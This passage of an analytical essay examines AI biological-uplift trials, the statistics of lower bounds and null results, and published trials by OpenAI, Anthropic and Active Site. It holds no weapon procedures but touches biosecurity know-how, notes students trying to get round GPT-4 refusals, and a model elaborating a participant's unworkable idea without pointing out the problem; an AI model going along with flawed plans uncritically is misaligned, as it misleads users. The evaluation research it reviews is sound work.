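Finally, the tested version of a model may differ from the released one. If the tested version is weaker, the floor is low but usually still valid. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that OpenAI's report on o1, an early reasoning model, was largely not about the model OpenAI released. The floor can be false if the tested version is stronger than the released one. Amazon retrained its model after its radiological finding, so the original trial's scores no longer set a floor on what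 an ordinary user could get from the release.

Trials with a helpful-only model raise the same problem through premise 2, because their results apply to attackers who can get past the safeguards or remove them. It is reasonable to assume attackers can do this with an open-weight model, but a developer has to argue for that assumption when the model is available only through the developer's own service. The helpful-only version is also not always stronger. On one of OpenAI's protein-prediction tests, Astra scored 0.40 and a new helpful-only model scored 0.35. On another, the helpful-only model scored 0.45 and Astra scored 0.42. These differences are small and may be due to chance. OpenAI reported the higher result for the first test, which is sensible when looking for a maximum but introduces a little of the selection bias described above.

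### Uplift and capability can move in opposite directions

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that safety research should ask less about whether a model ever produces dangerous content and more about whether it meaningfully increases the harm its users can do. Both questions matter, but answering one doesn't answer the other. Inconsistent use of the word "uplift" adds to the confusion. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next, which doesn't involve comparing people with and without a model.

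Suppose an older model raises novices' success rate on some task from 10% to 30%. A few years later, free tools have improved, so novices succeed 40% of the time without the new model and 60% with it.

| | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 |
| Newer model | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

Users of the newer model succeed twice as often as users of the older one, but the risk ratio has halved and the difference hasn't changed. A policy that required stronger protections when a model tripled the success rate would apply to the older model but not the newer one. If free tools later reached 60% too, the newer model's uplift would be zero, although the model would be just as capable.

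In Amazon's trial, the model also passed the test for expert-level instruction in all four domains but showed material uplift in only one. Gupta and colleagues found opposite effects on creating and revising plans, and access to the model was associated with significantly worse plans on at least one measure.

A capable model can make people do worse in several ways. It may be right most of the time but confidently wrong at a step where a novice can't spot the error. Users may stop checking other sources, or lose time on suggestions they don't understand. The interface matters too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* attributes the problems in its trial runs partly to an AI system whose interface for video, voice and text was less refined than those of public models. Better software could remove that obstacle without any change to the model, so zero or negative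 uplift does not show that the model lacks the ability.

A positive result can set a floor on uplift, but only for people like the participants and only relative to the same alternative the trial used for comparison. If the lower confidence limit on uplift for a group of novices is 5 percentage points, the model can probably raise some people's chances of success by at least that much.

### Reading a null result

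Suppose none of the 50 people in a treatment arm completes the task. The floor is then zero, which is valid but uninformative, because no success rate can be lower. The result does set an upper limit on *S*, the success rate under the strategy that participants used. If *S* were 5.8%, the chance that all 50 would fail would be 0.942⁵⁰, or about 5%. Researchers can therefore be 95% confident that people like these, using this model in this way, succeed less than about 6% of the time. This limit does not apply to *C*, the best success rate that any strategy could achieve.

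More often, a null result means that the difference between the arms was not statistically significant. Suppose that 30% of participants succeed with the model and 20% without it, with 50 people in each arm. The 95% confidence interval for uplift runs from about −7 to +27 percentage points, so the data are consistent with the model slightly reducing success or greatly increasing it. With 2,500 people in each arm and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 8 to 12 points. The upper end would then be a tight limit on the average effect, but only for that kind of participant, on that task, with that version of the model. If practised users with better tools could reach a 90% success rate, recruiting more novices would not reveal it.

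An average can also hide large effects on the people who matter most. If average uplift is at most 5 percentage points, the model could still take one participant in 20 from certain failure to certain success while doing nothing for the other 19. Paskov and colleagues observe that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects. This is clearly true of bioweapons, because one exceptional user could do enormous damage.

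Still, a null result can be informative without setting a ceiling. By METR's account, the Active Site result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. How far it should move anyone depends on how likely the trial was to detect a real effect. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a model doubles novices' success rate and an even chance that it makes no difference. A trial with 80% power would miss a real doubling 20% of the time, and would correctly find nothing 95% of the time if there was no effect. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a doubling after a null result is

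$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 0.17$$

In the earlier example, a trial about the size of Active Site's had 39% power to detect a doubling. With that power, the probability would fall only from 50% to 39%. Both figures concern novices like those in the trial. Drawing conclusions about more practised users requires a separate reason to think they would get similar results.

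Developers still rely on low scores when they decide which protections a model needs. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound, but in the same document it concludes that Astra doesn't belong in the highest category of biological risk because the model scored below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests for that category. This conclusion also assumes that better elicitation would not have raised the scores above the threshold.

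### Does a floor on planning apply to a real attack?

The most serious objection to the floor argument is that a high score on a written task may overstate the danger, because writing a good plan avoids the physical obstacles that make biological weapons difficult to develop. Ho and Berg quote a version of this objection from Norwood (2025), who accepts that AI could help with design but argues that developers would still have to test and revise a weapon in the physical world. They also cite virologists who point out that the necessary laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire secretly.

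In a hypothetical trial, 30% of participants write a workable plan, but only one in ten of those participants could carry it out. The success rate on the whole task is then 3%, so a developer who presented 30% as a floor on that rate would overstate it by a factor of ten.

This dispute is about the task *t* and doesn't affect the logic of the floor argument. The trial measured planning, and 30% is a valid floor on elicitable capability at planning. But that floor is much less useful for safety policies, which are about helping people make and use weapons, because planning is only part of that larger task. To set a floor on the larger task, a developer also needs evidence about how many people with a good plan could carry it out.

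Ho and Berg reply that quite a few people already have access to suitable facilities, and that expert virologists don't seem to consider hands-on skill much more important than the other difficulties. Neither point provides a number to replace the one in ten.

Developers concede part of the objection. Anthropic calls its planning trials "imperfect proxies" for real situations and claims only that they show the threat is plausible. OpenAI treats Astra as having high biological capability as a precaution, but adds that further laboratory uplift studies might change this conclusion. That caveat would be hard to reconcile with calling the evaluations a lower bound on how much the model helps people in a laboratory, though they could still be a lower bound on what it can do in the tests.

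Laboratory trials partly answer the objection because participants have to do the physical work. But Ho and Berg note that these trials could still overestimate uplift if the stand-in task is too simple, or if researchers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. A laboratory result is a floor on what an attacker could do only if the attacker can get comparable facilities and the stand-in task is at least as hard as the real one.

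## What have trials of written planning found?

In most of the uplift trials that developers have published, participants write a plan or answer technical questions, and experts grade their work. In the earliest large trial, in 2024, the model's help was too small to distinguish from chance. By late 2025, PhD biologists with a model scored about twice as many marks as those without one, although their work still contained mistakes that would have made it fail in a laboratory.

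### OpenAI's GPT-4 trial

OpenAI published its trial of GPT-4 in January 2024. The participants were 50 people with a PhD in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people used only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating and using a biological threat. Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and based each on a different process and agent, so that participants could not combine their answers into a working plan.

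Graders marked accuracy on a 10-point scale. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points more than those without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Neither group worked faster with the model, and OpenAI saw no sign that it made answers more original. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

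The result is less reassuring given OpenAI's footnote that "this difference would be statistically significant" if it had tested only total accuracy and so had not needed the correction. OpenAI did not specify which group it meant, but it was probably the experts, whose gain was much larger than the students'. Total accuracy would have been a reasonable primary endpoint. OpenAI also warned that standard statistical tests guard mainly against false alarms, whereas in a safety test missing a real danger could do far more harm. It had limited the trial to 100 people, partly so that fewer people would learn about biological threats, and a sample that small could detect only very large effects.

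The trial cannot show whether experts gain more from a model than students do, because only the experts had a version that did not refuse. About 10% of student conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of expert conversations, and students spent some time trying to get round the refusals. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended. Some people in both treatment groups never used the model, which probably lowered the averages, though a real attacker might not use it either.

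A one-sided test that is significant at the 5% level is equivalent to a 95% lower confidence limit above zero. If the footnote refers to the experts, and if total accuracy is the only outcome that counts, the trial supports a floor on uplift of just above zero points. That floor applies to experts who answer separate research questions with a version of GPT-4 that does not refuse. The best estimate of their average gain is 0.88 points, but the true gain could be smaller. The trial sets no floor on uplift in writing a complete plan, because no participant wrote one.

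### Anthropic's acquisition-planning trials

In 2025, Anthropic ran two-day trials in which participants wrote something closer to a whole plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers, each group had only eight to ten members, whom Anthropic hired through two contractors. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

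Anthropic reported that participants with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group. Their plans had substantially fewer critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to make an otherwise sound plan fail. RAND's earlier exercise had found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models. That is plausible, but averages from groups this small are imprecise. In a group of eight, one person who scores 40 percentage points higher raises the average by five points.

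### PhD biologists and a harder task

Anthropic also ran a series of trials in which PhD-level biologists wrote out every step of a demanding virology procedure. Graders used a rubric that included 18 possible critical failures. The table combines results from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026. A dash marks a figure missing from both cards' accounts of the trials.

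| Model | People with the model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures | Score relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | – | 0.403 | 9.57 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 2 | 0.498 | 8.36 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.668 | 5.8 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | – | 6.6 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | – | 4.3 | – |

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two results that it would treat as an important signal of growing capability: an average score more than twice the control group's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The trial produced neither, but the average score of 0.668 was 1.97 times the control group's, which puts the control average at about 0.339. A control average of 0.334 would have made the ratio 2. The control group had 11 members, so one of them scoring about six percentage points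 lower would have been enough. A trial of this size cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, or from many values well above and below it.

The ratio also understates how much better participants did with the newer model. Between the Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 trials, the average score with the model rose by about a third, but the ratio rose by only 8% because the control group's score also rose, from about 0.27 to 0.34. The control group probably improved because Anthropic gave both arms four days instead of two. The extra time presumably helped the participants with the model too, so the newer model accounts for only part of their improvement.

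For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared 12 people who had a helpful-only version of the model with 10 who had Opus 4.6 and 6 who had only the internet. Each person had 16 hours for the task. The Mythos Preview group's protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures and were significantly better than the control group's. Secondary accounts often give average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it. Anthropic's text does not state either figure, and another reading of its chart puts the control group at 0.27, so the critical failure counts are safer to rely on.

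Even those comparisons need care. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, and chance could also produce a difference of this size between groups of ten. The card for Mythos Preview gives the Opus 4.5 average as 5.6, whereas the original card gave 5.8. Regrading might explain the discrepancy, which is too small to affect the conclusions.

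No participant produced a complete protocol, and all but two made at least four critical errors. The lower bound on success at the whole written task is therefore zero. By the method in the previous section, 12 failures out of 12 are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%, because at that rate all 12 would fail about 5% of the time (0.78¹²).

The trial does support a lower bound on how well people using the model can avoid errors in a written protocol. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence, working for 16 hours with a helpful-only Mythos Preview, avoided an average of 13.7 of the 18 critical failures. Allowing for the small sample would lower that figure somewhat, and part of the performance was the biologists' own. The trial doesn't support a lower bound on real-world success, because by Anthropic's definition any one of the four or so remaining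 failures would ruin the procedure. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be difficult for experts to carry out.

### The average and the best few

An average of 4.3 critical failures could mean that everyone was about equally far from success, or that most people were hopeless and a few came close. These possibilities have very different implications for risk. Suppose that every participant has the same chance of avoiding each critical failure and that the 18 chances are independent. An average of 4.3 failures implies a chance of 1 − 4.3/18 = 0.761 for each one. The chance of avoiding them all is then

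$$0.761^{18} = 0.007$$

or fewer than one protocol in a hundred. Now suppose instead that nine people in ten have a chance of 0.738 each time, and one in ten has a chance of 0.97. The average number of failures is still 4.3, but the share of complete protocols is

$$0.9 \times 0.738^{18} + 0.1 \times 0.97^{18} = 0.062$$

or about 6%, nearly all of them from the talented tenth. A trial with 12 people drawn from this population would have almost an even chance of seeing no complete protocol at all.

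In Anthropic's trials, the average number of critical failures per protocol fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, but the best protocol written with each model had two. Mythos Preview may have helped weaker participants more than stronger ones. However, the best of 10 or 12 results is a noisy measure, so a repeat of the trial could easily give a different pattern.

Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 critical failures would have met the benchmark Anthropic had registered for Opus 4.5, which was fewer than 4.5. For the new trial, however, Anthropic set the benchmark for notable performance at fewer than 1.8. If failures are independent and everyone is equally able, the old benchmark would be met once about 0.6% of attempts produced a complete protocol, and the new one only once about 15% did. Anthropic had called the old benchmark highly conservative and warned that it might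 change. It justified the new one on the grounds that the procedure was already known and published. Both reasons are fair, but changing the benchmark between models makes the trend harder to see.

Anthropic's second trial of Mythos Preview focused on the best performer instead of the average. Ten PhD-level biologists, again without weapons or biodefence experience, had up to 16 hours to develop a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if even one plan was credible, owed a lot to the model and was distinguishable from what earlier models had made possible. No plan met this standard. The graders found technical gaps in even the best plans, and in some cases the model had elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem.

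One success in ten is a sensible standard, because an attack needs only one capable person. But a group of ten can easily miss people who are rare. If 5% of biologists like these could write such a plan, there is a 60% chance that a group of ten would include none of them. The card describes no control group for this trial, so Anthropic relied on the graders to judge how much of each plan was due to the model.

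### Teams with Claude Mythos 5

By June 2026 Anthropic was using teams to test Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Claude Fable 5, which it released more widely with additional safeguards. Each of the five three-person teams had a PhD biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models. These teams resemble an organised group more than a lone amateur, and the experienced user reduces the risk that the model does badly only because nobody knows how to use it.

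The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but Anthropic's stress tests found critical gaps in every plan. The lower bound on complete plans is therefore still zero. The teams' own reports are weak evidence of uplift because Anthropic describes no teams working without the model, and people are not good at judging how they would have done without help they had. A parallel chemistry trial had a control group of three PhD chemists who used only the internet, while seven others had the model. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the controls, but three people are a weak baseline.

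Later models have added little evidence of this kind. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judges the model no more capable overall than Fable 5. For Mythos 5.1, which followed in September 2026, Anthropic lists red-teaming and a tabletop planning exercise as its human-run evaluations, but no controlled uplift trial.

### Should the participants be novices or experts?

Some biosecurity writers argue that trials with novices give warning too late. An expert knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so a model becomes useful to experts first. By the time novices succeed in a trial, people with partial training may have been getting dangerous help for years. Past attackers also included trained scientists. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had graduate degrees, and US investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax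 letters on a senior biodefence researcher.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass killing if they could. A country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology PhDs would then have about 300 potential attackers, of whom only 0.2 on average would have a biology PhD. Novices outnumber experts by about 1,500 to 1, so they pose the greater total risk unless an expert is more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed.

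As long as novices almost never succeed, an expert's advantage could easily be that large. The reply also depends on experts being no more likely than anyone else to want to attack, which the historical cases give some reason to doubt. Testing people with relevant training therefore makes more sense for early warning. Novice trials become more important for estimating total risk as models get closer to being able to guide an untrained person through the whole process.

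Anthropic's chemistry results with Mythos 5 suggest that expertise still helps people get more from the models. The more expertise the user had, the more capability the model provided. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. During testing of Mythos Preview, several experts thought the model helped most in areas the user knew least about, but one cautioned that people may simply fail to notice mistakes outside their own field.

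Anthropic's tabletop exercise points the other way. Six PhD biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If all the teams were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five, so the result is consistent with the advantage having disappeared but does not establish it. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

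When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the others. Together, the exercises suggest that a capable model leaves only a small gap between biologists from neighbouring fields, but they provide no evidence about people without a PhD.

This matters because one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns known biological weapons and people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists the virology trial as evidence about known biological weapons, but the participants had PhDs. Their results give a lower bound on what a PhD biologist could do with the model, and someone with only an undergraduate degree might do much worse. It is safer to infer from novices to experts, because an expert with the same model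 should be able to do at least what a novice did, though that lower bound may be low.

### How much developers publish

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. It entered "None" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, presumably because it was looking at then-current models. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 was already 18 months old, and Ho and Berg mention a text-based trial that Meta ran for Llama 3.

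OpenAI does not appear to have repeated its trial for GPT-6 Astra, and the biological tests it reports in detail for that model had no human participants. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for chemical and biological risks but, according to Ho and Berg, gave no details beyond mentioning red-teaming. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro often described a test as informative without giving its results. He said Anthropic's much longer model card did the same in several places.

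In a piece Epoch AI published on 13 June 2025, Ho and Berg argued that developers disclosed too little about most of their tests for outsiders to judge them. Anthropic had not published the rubric for its acquisition trial or explained where its risk thresholds came from. It also gave a figure of 0.8 for "raw uplift", the trial's main measure, without defining the term. Ho and Berg guessed that this was the gain from the model divided by the score with the model, which gives 0.8 for a fivefold improvement.

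Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed rubric could show an attacker what a good plan looks like. But Ho and Berg noted that developers also left out harmless details, such as how hard testers had tried to elicit the model's abilities. Developers have a commercial reason to test weakly or report low numbers, because a finding of high risk brings extra restrictions. Outsiders had to take the results largely on trust. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger protections to Opus 4, because the evidence was too uncertain to rule out the danger.

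Reporting then improved for a while. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic published the thresholds it had registered before the trial. For Mythos Preview, it gave the size of each arm, the hours allowed, the participants' background and the structure of the rubric, which had 96 points in addition to the 18 critical failures. Amazon described the criteria and group sizes for the study of its unreleased model in more detail than Anthropic did in any of its cards. Reflection published the results of its small comparison of two models.

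The Mythos 5 card gave less detail. It summarised the team trial in a few lines, without scores or a count of critical gaps, although this was the model Anthropic found hardest to place relative to its threshold for novel weapons. Even the fuller Mythos Preview account doesn't list which critical failures each participant made. If different people failed at different steps, a team that pooled its drafts might avoid most of the errors, whereas a failure shared by all 12 participants would be stronger evidence of a limit in the model. Anthropic could number the steps instead of naming them, which would show the pattern without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

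MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an outside assessment of Anthropic's reasoning about chemical and biological risk. It urged the company to run larger evaluations with human participants and to work with third parties on new tests and independent risk assessments.

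## What have trials in a working laboratory found?

Trials of written planning don't test whether people could carry out their plans. Few researchers have tested this with novices in a real laboratory, and only one such trial has been large. In the summer of 2025, Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with the leading AI models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than participants with only the internet. The models may have helped with some individual tasks. A later analysis of participants' conversations with the models suggests that wrong advice was part of what held them back.

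### How the Active Site trial worked

About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half of all participants had a background in a biological subject. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, and they averaged about 5 out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience. Those who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, against a population average of 100, so the participants were probably better than most people at solving unfamiliar problems.

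All participants had four hours of general training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the treatment arm and 76 to the control arm. Each arm had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) between 26 June and 22 August. The treatment arm could use the internet and any of the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week.

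The models ran without safety classifiers but may still have been trained to refuse harmful requests. However, the materials were harmless, and Hong and colleagues do not mention refusals among the participants' difficulties.

The control arm had search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the laptops and the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. Four of the 76 control participants admitted to using AI tools during the study, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

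The five tasks together modelled viral reverse genetics, which means producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were a warm-up, three core tasks and a measurement task, in that order. The first core task was cell culture, which is growing cells in the laboratory. This account calls the other two the second and third core tasks. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method, learn to use the equipment and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

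Two couriers collected the participants' samples and mixed those from both arms before passing them on, so the staff who tested them did not know who had used a model. The tests relied mostly on instruments and fixed criteria. This is a considerable advantage over planning trials, where graders may pass a plan that would not work. After the trial, the researchers made one criterion easier because participants had received too little material to reach the original target. They did so before learning who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen the new target to favour either arm.

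### The main result

Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as the primary outcome. Four of the 77 people in the treatment arm completed all three, compared with five of the 76 in the control arm. The researchers tested only for an improvement and found no sign of one (p = 0.759).

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
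|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measurement task | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

One more success in the treatment arm would have made the two arms almost equal. The interval for the primary outcome is wide enough that the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. With so few successes in either arm, the trial had a low chance of detecting even a doubling.

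The evidence of a benefit is strongest for cell culture. In the full sample, the difference of 13.6 percentage points just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with the models and 62.5% without them, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Participants with models also tended to succeed sooner. Half had completed the task by day 31, compared with day 45 in the control arm.

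Hong and colleagues conclude that access to the models improved performance at cell culture. The benefit is likely to be real, but the evidence is a little weaker than their conclusion suggests, and the size of the benefit is uncertain. They tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125. Restricting the analysis to people with good attendance also weakens the protection of random assignment, because those people may differ between the arms. This problem is probably small, since similar numbers in each arm (12 and 13) fell short of the attendance requirement.

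### What the later analyses add

After seeing how few people had completed the core sequence, the researchers ran an analysis they had not planned in advance, using a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. They assumed that the effects of AI access on the different tasks were related, so evidence from one task could inform the estimate for another. The model also allowed for differences in skill between participants.

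Pooling raised the estimated risk ratio for the core sequence from 0.79 to 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. (A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, if the statistical model's assumptions are right.) The estimate rose above 1 because participants with AI access had done better on four of the five tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial for general readers, gives only this interval, rounded to 0.69 to 2.4. A reader could mistake it for the observed result, in which participants with AI access did slightly worse on the core sequence.

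The pooled estimate for a typical task of this kind, including tasks outside the trial, was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the observed primary outcome also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence. That interval covers the three core tasks together and uses only the people who completed them, while the pooled interval is for a hypothetical new task and depends on the pooling assumption.

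Hong and colleagues put the probability that the models help with a typical task at 85.5%. That estimate is reasonable if the tasks are alike, but five is a small number of tasks for judging how much the effect varies. The models apparently helped with cell culture but not with the second core task, so an average of the two may not describe either well.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the treatment arm than of the control arm reached the step. The exception was final success at the second core task. Active Site's summary reports the same direction but gives the count as 16 of 17 steps. In a further statistical model, the probability that AI access helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

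The 22 steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few people who do well can put their arm ahead at every step. If the steps were independent and the models made no difference, the treatment arm would lead on at least 21 of them in only about one trial in 180,000, but that figure overstates the strength of the evidence. The probabilities of 81% to 96% are a better guide, and they are suggestive but not conclusive.

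The researchers had also registered a simpler measure of partial progress in advance, with one milestone per task. On this measure, the treatment arm did better on three of the last four tasks and was almost level on the other, but none of the differences was significant. The milestones were also imperfect. On the third core task, 18% of the treatment arm met the criterion for success but only 13% met the one for the milestone, so some participants succeeded without meeting the milestone criterion.

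### What the trial bounds

The 5.2% success rate in the treatment arm is an estimate from four successes, so the floor it supports is lower. An exact calculation finds the success rate *p* at which four or more people out of 77 would succeed only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=4}^{77}\binom{77}{k}p^k(1-p)^{77-k}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.018$$

The one-sided 95% lower limit is therefore 1.8%. The lower end of the more common two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail, is 1.4%. Either is a valid lower bound on how often novices like these complete the core sequence with mid-2025 models.

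The same one-sided calculation gives a lower bound of 2.6% for the control arm, where five of 76 people succeeded without a model. This is higher than the bound for the arm with model access, so the trial provides no positive lower bound on the models' uplift for the core sequence.

The lower limit on the success rate is much higher for cell culture, at about 59%, based on 53 successes in the treatment arm. Most of that performance came from the participants and the internet rather than the model, since more than half of the control arm also succeeded. In the full sample, the lower limit on uplift for cell culture is just below zero.

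These floors also apply only to work in a good laboratory. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up equipment, and some tasks were easier than their real equivalents. The researchers kept the tasks separate for safety, so nobody had to join them together. Completing the core sequence meant passing three separate tests, so even the 1.8% is not a floor on the share of novices who could make a virus from scratch.

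The trial is more informative about how high the average result could have been. If the true success rate with the models were above about 11.5%, four or fewer successes out of 77 would occur less than 5% of the time. The 95% interval for uplift on the core sequence runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. A large improvement is therefore unlikely for an average novice who used these models as the participants did.

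None of these limits is a ceiling on what a model can be made to do. The 2.62 limit applies to the average effect among people who had four hours of training and a standard chat interface, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

### How participants used the models

Participants in the treatment arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so most of them were using the models. But each participant's total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They also kept using other sources, and participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show what a technique looks like when it is done properly, which is hard to convey in text.

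The researchers counted image uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models, because they could not export files from Claude. Some of the 40% of the treatment arm who are often said never to have uploaded an image may therefore have sent photographs to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all the tokens.

Between weeks two and eight of the trial, people in the control arm became more confident that AI would have helped them, while people in the treatment arm became less confident that it had. Both arms found the work about equally frustrating and demanding throughout, so the treatment arm's loss of confidence probably reflects experience with the models more than fatigue. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, gave a likely reason in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. He said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but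 were wrong".

Neither the number of tokens people used per session nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. Hong and colleagues treat this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use brings better results. But the researchers did not assign people to use the models more or less. People whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit of heavier use. The interval for the token-use estimate was also wide enough to include both a modest harm and a substantial benefit.

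### What the transcripts revealed

Some readers thought the trial's result confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which no chatbot can supply. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND that helps distinguish between these explanations. The researchers used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants had done, and read the participants' conversations with the models.

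They began with a part of the second core task that required no manual skill. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right materials from a list and a suitable method for combining them. A model with enough information should have been able to do this, and a mistake would ruin the task however careful the participant was afterwards.

In the original analysis, requesting the correct materials seemed to be only a minor obstacle. Of the 60 people in the treatment arm who requested any materials, 56 counted as having requested the correct ones, but only 12 of those 56 completed the task. The other 44 appeared to have failed during the laboratory work.

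The original count was too generous because many participants had requested a range of materials that happened to include the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination of materials, and four more had the right materials but the wrong method. Only 29 had a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% under the original count.

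The new count changes the explanation for most of the failures. Of the 65 people in the treatment arm who did not complete the second core task, 17 never requested materials, 31 made a choice that could not have worked, and 17 made a workable choice but still failed. Lack of manual skill is the most natural explanation only for the last group, and even some of them may have followed bad advice at the bench.

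Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They report that mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled poorly written prompts much worse. They expect a new trial with better models could find more uplift.

That expectation is reasonable, but the 41% probably overstates what correct advice would have achieved. People who chose the right materials may have been more careful or more able, and so more likely to succeed at the bench. A generous estimate would assume that all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice and that 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 people would then have completed the second core task, instead of 12. Four of the actual 12 also completed the other two core tasks. If one-third of the 25 had done the same, about eight of the 77 (11%) would have finished the core sequence.

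That would be double the observed rate, but still not significantly different from the control arm's five out of 76. A trial of this size could therefore have produced another null result even if every participant had received perfect advice on this step.

The analysis also doesn't settle whether the models made people's choices better or worse than the internet did. Hong and colleagues had reported that the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates, but they used the original, generous count. Answering the question would require comparing what people in both arms used at the bench.

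### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

Before the trial, the researchers used pilot work to estimate how many people would succeed at each core task. These estimates help show where the models fell short.

| Core task | Expected, internet only | Expected, with models | Actual, internet only | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
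| Third core task | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

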